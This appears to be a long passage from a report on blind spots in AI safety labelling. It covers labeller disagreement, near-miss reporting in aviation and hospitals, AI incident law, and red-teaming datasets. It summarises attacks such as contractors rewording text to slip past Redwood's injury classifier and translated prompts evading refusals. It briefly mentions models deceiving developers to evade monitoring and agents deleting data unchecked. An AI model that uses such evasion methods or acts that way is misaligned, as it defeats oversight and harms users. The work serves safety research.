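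Outsiders can easily overlook many of the harms. A model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. When a user who felt unsafe leaving home asked for everything that could go wrong outdoors, a model gave a full list. The list looks helpful, but it feeds the user's anxiety.

The two labellers disagreed on 143 replies, or 27.2%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

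*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here the labellers agreed on 72.8% of replies, and about 26% of all their labels were "harmful". Two people who each assigned that share of "harmful" labels at random would agree about 61% of the time, so kappa is roughly (0.728 − 0.611)/(1 − 0.611), or 0.30. Kim and colleagues report a mean of 0.31, with values from 0.10 to 0.72.

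Agreement, measured by kappa, was lowest for replies that pitied or glorified disabled people (0.09) and for those that ignored a disability where it was relevant (0.18). Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only 33 and 30 replies. Kappa can also be low when almost all labels are the same, because chance agreement is then high. The largest share of disputed replies, 33%, was in two other categories: denial of human rights and advice about a person's identity, such as encouragement to hide a disability.

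A fifth labeller settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 replies harmful. The rule for combining labels therefore makes a large difference to how harmful the models appear:

| A reply counts as harmful if | Harmful replies | Share of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers say so | 67 | 12.8% |
| Both say so, or the fifth labeller does after a dispute | 124 | 23.6% |
| Either labeller says so | 210 | 40.0% |

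The four labellers gave the highest scores to prompts in categories close to their own experience of disability. This could mean they recognised those harms better or minded them more.

Specialist training doesn't remove such differences either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to people describing mental health problems. They used the same written criteria, but their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one prioritised safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. An average of their ratings might describe a reply that none of them would recommend. Jafari and colleagues conclude that larger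 groups of labellers couldn't resolve such differences, but three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

### What labellers add in their own words

Labellers sometimes notice a harm that the form doesn't let them record. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge images from a set of 1,000, all AI-generated from prompts intended to produce harmful pictures without openly asking for them. The form covered categories such as violence, sexual content and stereotypes, and labellers left 5,372 optional comments.

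In their comments, some labellers raised dangers outside the categories, such as the risk of a child falling from a rail they were hanging from. Other comments showed that many labellers judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and most labellers marked the result violent because the paint looked like blood. Some read a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others dismissed the distortion as a technical flaw.

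The comments also suggested that an obvious harm can distract from a less obvious one. Nudity seemed to outweigh stereotypes when an image contained both, so a correct "sexual" label could hide that nobody had considered the stereotype. Wang and colleagues propose asking labellers for a primary and a secondary concern.

Ratings also depended on who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, White labellers gave the images an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black labellers gave averages of 1.09 and 1.23. Labellers who are asked only whether an image is "harmful" must each decide whom to consider.

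Comments can reveal a danger even if only one person notices it, which makes them useful for finding blind spots. But they over-represent labellers who comment often. A third of the labellers wrote no comments, while 14% wrote more than 20 each and produced at least 35% of the total.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods need at least one labeller to respond differently from the rest. Suppose labellers score how dangerous a reply is, and write labeller *j*'s score for reply *i* as

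*L*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *d*ᵢ is the true danger, *c*ᵢ is the error that all labellers share, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the labeller's own deviation. The difference between labellers *j* and *k* is then

*L*ᵢⱼ − *L*ᵢₖ = *e*ᵢⱼ − *e*ᵢₖ.

Disagreement between labellers can't reveal an error they all share, because that error cancels out when their ratings are compared. If three labellers rate a reply's danger 1, 2 and 1 out of 5, the differences between their ratings are the same whether the true danger is 1 or 5.

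The same problem arises with "safe" and "unsafe" labels. If three labellers each have an independent 10% chance of catching a covert harm, all three will mark it "safe" 73% of the time (0.9³). If none of them can see it, they will all mark it "safe" every time.

In DisaBench, the fifth labeller reviewed the 143 disputed replies but not the 315 that both labellers had called safe. Reviewing disputes is a sensible use of a specialist's time, but it can't find harms that both labellers missed. To find those, a developer also has to send the specialist some of the replies that both labellers called safe.

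A language model can also disagree with a unanimous group. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human labellers on offensive and hateful posts. The models were less certain about posts on which people disagreed. But when a model chose a rating that no person had given, the larger models tended to be more confident than the smaller ones. Such a rating could point to something that everybody overlooked, or the model could be wrong, and we can't tell which from the human labels.

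### Recruiting different labellers

An error that labellers share becomes visible when a developer adds someone who doesn't share it. Suppose a reply recommends a harmful dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist has a 90% chance of noticing. The table shows the effect of replacing one of three ordinary labellers with the pharmacist, assuming all labellers judge independently.

| Labellers | All say "safe" | They disagree | Majority says "unsafe" |
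|---|---|---|---|
| Three who each catch 10% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 2.8% |
| Two who each catch 10%, and a pharmacist | 8.1% | 91.0% | 17.2% |
| Three who catch none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two who catch none, and a pharmacist | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The pharmacist's labels flag the danger, but majority vote discards most or all of these warnings. To use them, a developer has to keep the individual labels and investigate the dissenting ones.

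Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, suppose the 100 covertly unsafe ones recommend harmful doses. Each labeller still catches 95% of the 200 openly unsafe replies, but only the pharmacist recognises the harmful doses, and flags 90 of them. Nobody flags a harmless reply. If the method starts from the majority vote, it counts those 90 flags as false alarms. It then estimates that a reply flagged only by the pharmacist has about a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, so it still labels those 90 replies safe.

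The pharmacist also has to see the relevant replies. If 5 people in a pool of 100 are pharmacists and each reply goes to three labellers at random, only about 14% of replies will reach a pharmacist. Sending every reply about medicines to a pharmacist would work much better, but the developer first has to know that medicines are a problem.

When developers don't know what they are missing, they can ask the people likely to be affected. Before writing the DisaBench prompts, Kim and colleagues held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and tested several models. They began without a fixed list of harms, and participants identified problems that general lists cover in too little detail, such as replies that get worse after a user mentions a disability. Recruiting by age, gender and race, as DICES did, may help reveal dangers that those groups experience differently, but it includes people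 with specialist knowledge, such as pharmacists, only by chance.

New labellers can't help with dangers that leave no evidence in the example, such as malicious code in a package with an ordinary name.

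## What can near-miss reporting teach about dangers nobody labels?

People notice some dangers only when something goes wrong or almost does. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the people involved may learn about a danger that no labeller could have recognised beforehand. Aviation has collected accounts of near misses for fifty years. Researchers in aviation and in hospitals have measured how much such accounts leave out.

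### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

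The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can report an event they think was unsafe. An analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the reporter. If the report points to a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to act. The system has received over 2.3 million reports, and NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts.

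A crew may be the only people who know they flew too low, and reporting it amounts to a confession. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects crews who report. NASA receives the reports because it is not the regulator. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

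If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation on record from the previous five years. Pilots have more protection after a near miss than after a crash, because the waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

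Near-miss reporting produces a large collection of dangers that somebody noticed and chose to write down. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of the reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Some events go unreported because people don't know the system exists or decide the event was too minor. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

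### What flight recorders show

Aircraft also record their own movements, so an airline can count some of the events that pilots leave out. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate*, examined 123,140 flights by a major European airline between 2019 and 2021. Monitoring of the recorded data flagged 3,702 events, such as flying too fast or receiving a warning about terrain. Pilots had filed reports on 398 of them, or 10.75%. (These reports went to the airline, not to ASRS.)

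| Accident the event could lead to | Events recorded | Reported by pilots | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Running off the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |

Pilots had to report some collision warnings, which helps explain the first row. The last row is more worrying, because the events that could lead to running off a runway had the highest average severity score. They made up 63% of the recorded events but only 25% of the reports. Even in the most severe band, pilots reported about one event in five.

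Nichanian and colleagues suggest that pilots recognise outside threats, such as another aircraft, more readily than problems with their own flying, such as descending too fast just before landing. Runway events also come with fewer cockpit warnings and happen when pilots are busiest. But the pilots may have noticed many of these events and either decided they weren't worth reporting or preferred not to draw attention to their own errors, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

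Recorders have gaps too. They reveal an event only if somebody has decided what to look for in the data, and they can't show what the crew was thinking. The pilots who narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles could explain what they had misunderstood, which nobody could have learned from a record of their height and speed.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. They compared three ways of finding injuries caused by medical care, using 795 patient records from three large American hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes. The three methods were each hospital's voluntary reporting system, automated indicators that search the diagnostic codes hospitals assign when patients leave, and a review of the records guided by "triggers".

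A trigger is an entry in a patient's record that often accompanies harm, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, scan the record for triggers. When they find one, they read further to decide whether medical care injured the patient and how badly. A doctor then checks their conclusion.

| Method | Harmful events found, of 393 | Share | Harmed patients identified in one hospital |
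|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% | 0% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Trigger review | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% |

The last column comes from a separate, much more thorough review of all the available information about each patient at one of the hospitals. The trigger review also raised no false alarms there.

A trigger can reveal harm that staff never recognised, because they record the trigger as part of their ordinary work. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy for Patient Safety*, gives the example of naloxone, an antidote to opioids. A nurse who gives naloxone to a dangerously drowsy patient writes down the dose, as with any other drug. The nurse may think of this as routine care and never ask whether an earlier dose of painkiller was too high. A reviewer who sees the entry has a reason to ask. There may be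 another explanation, such as opioids the patient took before arriving, so a trigger is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the treatment caused harm.

Staff probably recognised some of the unreported injuries, so not all of them were blind spots. Sharek notes that reports take time to write and that staff often expect to be punished for reporting. The comparison is also slightly unfair to voluntary reports, because they often describe near misses, while Classen and colleagues counted only events that had injured someone.

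Their figures for the three methods add up to exactly 393. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers counted each event under only one method. If the methods didn't overlap, the trigger review missed four of the eight deaths, all four of which the automated indicators found. All the researchers were affiliated with the institute that developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study. But the gap has also appeared in other hospitals. Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* describes a later review of 22,589 records in six countries, in which the same tool again found more than ten times as many harmful events as incident reports did.

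Peter Hibbert, who led that review, still considers reports useful for detecting rare, serious and new kinds of incident, and for explaining how they happened. The 2011 study offers little support for the claim about serious incidents, since voluntary reports caught none of the 22 events in its two most severe categories. The case is stronger for new kinds of incident, because staff can report something that isn't on any list. Triggers are chosen in advance, so an injury that leads to no antidote, abnormal result or other listed sign can go unnoticed.

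### When a lucky escape looks like safety

Even people who see a near miss may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

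In further experiments, participants had to make risky decisions, such as whether to drive a Mars rover when bad weather threatened. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, even when they estimated its probability to be the same as the others did.

A good outcome is some evidence of safety, but often very little. Suppose a labeller thinks it equally likely that an agent's shortcut causes harm 1% of the time or 10% of the time. After seeing the shortcut work once, the labeller should lower the probability of the worse case only from 50% to

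0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 47.6%.

A labeller who goes by results would instead mark the shortcut "safe" whenever it worked. If the shortcut causes harm 10% of the time, 90% of the labels would be "safe", and a classifier trained on them would learn to pass it. This could easily happen with recordings of self-driving cars or AI agents, where the labeller sees how the episode ends. For example, an agent might delete a folder without checking for a backup, and the folder might turn out to be unimportant.

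The wording of the labelling instructions may help. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more cautious if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened rather than one that did not happen. A developer could ask labellers what would have happened if the folder had been important. It could also stop the recording before the outcome, but that would hide useful evidence when the outcome reveals a danger that nobody expected. Showing the outcome only after labellers give a first verdict would keep that evidence without letting it influence the first verdict.

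### Estimating what reviewers have missed

If two people check the same material separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Let the first reviewer find *n*₁ hazards and the second *n*₂, with *m* hazards found by both. The second reviewer has found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first reviewer's hazards. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, the same share applies to the unknown total *N*, so *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁. Rearranging gives

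*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose there are 100 hazards and each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding any one of them. On average, each finds 50, including 25 that the other also finds, so the estimate is 50 × 50/25 = 100, which is correct. If there are another 100 hazards that neither reviewer can see, the three counts and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 200.

The estimate can be too low even if every hazard is visible to some extent:

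| Hazards present | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each found 50% of the time | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 found 90% of the time and 50 found 10% of the time | 50 | 41 | 61 | 100 |
| 100 found 50% of the time and 100 never found | 50 | 25 | 100 | 200 |

In the second row, both reviewers find mostly the same obvious hazards. This overlap makes the search look nearly complete, even though the search missed most of the subtle hazards.

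The method can still show that reviewers have missed a lot. If two labellers each correctly flag 50 replies but agree on only five, there are probably hundreds more to find. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have missed little. Combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as pilots' reports and flight recorders, makes a danger less likely to escape both, but it can also distort the estimate. If the three hospital methods really had no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero.

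### What AI incident reports collect

Most official definitions of an AI incident require harm to have happened already. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main laws and databases:

| Law, organisation or database | Does it count near misses? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | No. It requires death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
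| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | No, though it covers more kinds of harm |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ("critical safety incident") | Only one kind, involving deception by a model |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, it includes "near harm" |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes, it includes events that potentially cause harm |

The exception in the American state laws applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Loss of control is a separate category, which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control for an hour through an ordinary software fault and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

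The reporting deadlines are fairly short. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

Many countries have no such duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of its twenty jurisdictions had no serious-incident reporting rule of their own, although EU law covers two of the ten, France and Germany. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six of 24 countries. It scored the two activities together, so the number that share near misses could be lower.

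The public databases accept near misses, but these are hard to find. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a collection of news media reports, and an error that a company catches before anyone gets hurt rarely makes the news. The database also takes submissions from the public. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), voluntary initiatives handle most of the reporting. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

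Aviation and banking have gone further. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as part of risk management. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation has done. Otherwise, companies may suppress reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests legal protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

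Protecting companies would reproduce only part of the aviation system. ASRS lets a mechanic or pilot report directly to NASA without going through an employer. The equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel for the engineers, moderators and labellers who see a system fail. Whistleblower laws offer some protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections along with a system for reporting harmful events. But whistleblowing usually means accusing somebody of wrongdoing, while most ASRS reporters describe a problem or their own mistake.

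### From incident records to training labels

A near-miss report describes an event, but a classifier needs the reply or action itself. A developer who wants to train on reports therefore has to keep the conversation or the record of the agent's steps. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need to know about changes to the agent's task and permissions. Keeping all this information can endanger users' privacy, but removing personal details can make a record less useful. Until 1995, for instance, the public ASRS data omitted the make and model of the aircraft.

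Someone then has to identify the step that created the danger. In an agent's record, that might be a wrong assumption twenty steps before the deletion that caused alarm. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* is a reasonable model for storing the result. It keeps the reporter's description alongside codes added by expert analysts, so researchers can return to the description if the codes leave something out.

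Records of near misses can supply "unsafe" examples but not "safe" ones, because most of the dangerous events go unreported. If the European airline had treated every unreported event as safe, it would have labeled 2,226 of the 2,327 runway events "safe". A classifier trained on those labels would give such events a danger score of about 0.04. To find safe examples, a developer has to check a sample of ordinary records, preferably on the same subjects as the reported ones, because otherwise the classifier may learn to flag the subject instead of the danger.

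Triggers could help find the unreported cases. A developer could search for times when an engineer restored a backup soon after an agent changed a database, or when a user returned to say that some advice had made them ill. Specialists would then check each case, as doctors do in hospitals. Developers would still need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

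One report can also lead to many labels. If an engineer reports that an agent nearly deleted the only copy of a customer's files, the developer can search its records for similar deletions, ask specialists to label them and add the danger to the labelling policy. It can then plant examples in the labelling queue as probe trials. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest tracking how many seriously wrong outputs people correct before anyone acts on them. Each correction is a near miss that could start the same process.

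Near-miss reporting can reveal a danger only if it has come close to causing harm and someone or something has recorded it. Developers have to provoke failures themselves to find dangers that have not yet appeared in use.

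## Whose imagination limits a red-team dataset?

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. It reveals only the failures that attackers think to provoke and that somebody recognises as failures.

### How developers build the dataset

A developer recruits attackers, who may be online workers, specialists or its own staff. It gives them instructions, which can range from a detailed list of harms to a loose request to make the chatbot misbehave. The attackers try to provoke failures, and they or separate labellers mark which attempts succeeded. The developer then retrains the system or its safety classifier on the results and has the attackers try again.

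Human perception sets a limit at two of these steps: thinking of an attack and recognising that it worked. Suppose attackers make *N* attempts, a share *a* of which involve a particular danger. The system fails in a share *v* of those, and labellers recognise a share *s* of the failures. The expected number of correctly labelled failures is then

*N* × *a* × *v* × *s*.

If one attempt in 10,000 involves the danger, 40,000 attempts will include about four. If the system fails half the time and labellers recognise one failure in ten, the dataset will contain 0.2 correctly labelled failures on average. Doubling the number of attempts raises this only to 0.4. If no attempts involve the danger, or labellers never recognise the failure, adding more attempts of the same kind won't help.

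Failures that nobody recognises do more harm than dangers that nobody tests, because they enter the dataset labelled "safe", while untested dangers are only missing from it.

### An early large collection

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on chatbots built by Anthropic. The attackers were 324 online workers in the United States, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, using their own idea of what "harmful" meant. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scored replies, and used its scores to filter one chatbot's replies and to train another.

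The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 attacks. The four people who rated the same attack often disagreed about whether it had worked. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

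Nobody asked the models for harmful code, although they had been trained on some code. The data also lacked a type of role-play attack that Anthropic's staff knew to be successful. Some workers saved time by reusing one request with only a few words changed, which made sense because many of them earned a fixed amount for every five conversations. Others asked about explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell if the answers would work.

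### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose injury, a danger that most people can recognise. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue fan-fiction stories one sentence at a time. A classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury or made one worse, and the model then tried again. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death.

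The initial training set had 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences of a story and a continuation. Labellers marked about 10% of them injurious, a high share because the researchers had picked out passages likely to involve injuries. Labellers could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as injurious to make the classifier cautious. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

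The researchers blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories, since a story can continue in many ways. Before the classifier had trained on any attacks, the filter cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary story prompts from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%. The classifier passed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in the test set.

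The researchers then collected attacks in three ways:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, producing 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 reworded earlier attacks, which added 12,514.
- Contractors edited injurious passages with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

Labellers checked the results and found that some of the examples were harmless. In an informal test, one contractor produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the software and one in 3.5 hours without it.

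Retraining the classifier on all three sets roughly doubled the time contractors using the software needed to find each failure. On ordinary stories, its estimated failure rate was 0.002%, too close to the original classifier's 0.003% to show an improvement.

### A more sober assessment

Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced injurious text. The team also regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After the team published the paper, one researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

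The retrospective reports that the software made contractors twice as fast, not ten times as fast. The informal test can't rule out the lower figure, because one success in 3.5 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 38 minutes. At that rate, the software's advantage would be about twofold.

The contractors' instructions partly explain why blatant injuries still got past the classifier. The contractors had to get its score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they mostly wrote vague or indirect injuries. Many also reused simple tactics that had worked before, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks. Redwood Research suspects the classifier learned to recognise the style of these attacks without becoming much more reliable elsewhere.

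The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and failed to learn much from the attacks. At a 50% threshold, it would have passed more than 99% of the software-assisted examples held back for checking. A larger model would probably do better, so the project doesn't show that this kind of training must fail. But a larger model wouldn't by itself make the attackers more inventive. Ziegler told Daniel Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the contractors had relied on a "handful of different strategies" and that others almost certainly existed.

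### What the injury figures measure

The same pool of labellers labelled the training data, decided which attacks had succeeded and labelled the final tests. The failure rates therefore measure how often the classifier disagreed with the labellers, and leave out any injury that both missed.

A small blind spot could change the main result considerably. Suppose labellers had missed 1% of the injuries in the ordinary test, or about 25, and the classifier had passed all of them. Of the roughly 72,700 continuations it passed, about 27 would then have been injurious instead of two. The failure rate would have been about 0.04%, more than ten times the published estimate. (This simple count leaves out the paper's adjustment for prompts that needed several tries.)

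Labellers may have missed far fewer injuries than that, since most injuries are obvious. Two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the ordinary test examples, but on 10.2% of the attacks. A third person settled these cases, so the results on attacks depend much more on what that person counted as injurious than the results on ordinary examples do. A misunderstanding with the labelling company had also removed the "unsure" option from the test, so labellers had to call doubtful cases either injurious or harmless.

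The researchers couldn't simply automate this judgement. As Ziegler explained to Filan, a model that could reliably tell whether a reworded passage still described an injury would be a better classifier than the one under attack, and they should have used it instead.

### Recruiting attackers by background

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's backgrounds help them attack a chatbot and, separately, whether they help them recognise its failures. Attackers tried to make the chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a specified group. The researchers planned for members of that group to make half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, and found no significant difference in success. This may be because the instructions told everyone which group to target and which rule to break, so the attackers had less to think of themselves.

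Background mattered more for recognising violations, as it does in ordinary safety labelling. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of dialogues. Outsiders did so less often, in 30% of dialogues according to the paper's text and 39% according to a table. Group members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark.

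Weidinger and colleagues also compared three red-team datasets with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They sorted all the conversations into 20 topics. The table shows some of the largest differences, as shares of each dataset:

| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
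| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Racism and gender or race bias | 3.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 41.7% |

The DEF CON data came from a public event at a hacker conference, where attackers often tried to get passwords. STAR's attackers concentrated on bias because they were instructed to. Advice, the topic that users flagged most, made up less than 2% of every red-team dataset. Users also flag replies that are merely unhelpful, so the number of flags doesn't measure danger. But bad advice can cause serious harm, and these attackers rarely looked for it.

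### Local harms and other languages

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open online challenge to find harmful outputs from image generators, received no prompts from Africa in its first round, although people there visited its website. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues instead worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. After workshops on AI safety, 524 people submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them.

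Existing lists had no place for some of the harms, such as images that broke religious norms or contained ominous symbols. In Nigeria, for example, some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft there. An outsider would probably see nothing wrong with it. Whether to treat such an image as unsafe is partly a question of values, but developers can't consider the objection if they never hear it.

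The local prompts were more varied in culture and language than those from the online challenge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the local project also collected almost nine times as many distinct prompts and gave participants training and regular feedback. The work was also distressing. In Punjab, where the researchers had budgeted for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

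People who face a prejudice can use their experience to test chatbots for it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had encountered prejudice against graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. The participants used their own experiences to draw out the same stereotypes from chatbots. They reported stress, but also a greater sense of agency. All 20 belonged to the targeted group, so the study can't show how many of these biases outsiders would have missed.

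A multilingual collection can record which harms take local knowledge to recognise. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and marked each as "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if not. One local prompt was a question about why the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education. Overall, 34% of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The English share was 42%, so English-speaking cultures have many local harms too.

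Training on local harms alone reduced harmful replies to global prompts by 77.8%, 11.6 percentage points more than training on global harms alone. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, so any local harm it failed to recognise would not appear in the results. The writers also worked from a given list of harm categories, which may have discouraged them from raising harms outside it.

### Automated attackers

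In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes or improves the attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at a series of challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially where systematic searching helped. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed creative reasoning.

Automated methods can also cover more subjects than they used to. *RedTopic* (2025) describes a system that found 50% more distinct kinds of failure, grouped by topic, in 100 interactions. But its developers used an existing list of harms to check how evenly the system covered them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories its attacks reach, so a system could get a perfect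 coverage score without looking for any other kind of threat. The paper also scores how much an attack differs from known ones, which rewards new methods of attack but not necessarily new kinds of harm.

The synthetic training data for *AprielGuard* has both limits of human red-teaming. Its unsafe examples come from a fixed list of 16 categories, and the developers used another model and a keyword search to remove any that had turned out safe. These checks would also remove a dangerous example if they failed to detect the danger.

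Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automation can search a list of harms efficiently but can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Cryptography offers a precedent. For years, researchers judged security systems mainly by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud found that almost all of it exploited faulty installation or human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later found further weaknesses. For example, an attacker could work out a secret key from the time a calculation takes.

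Gaikwad supported the argument with a small test on an open model. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 machine-translated versions in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A safety classifier labelled the replies, and no native speakers checked them, so some of the 35 could be labelling or translation errors.

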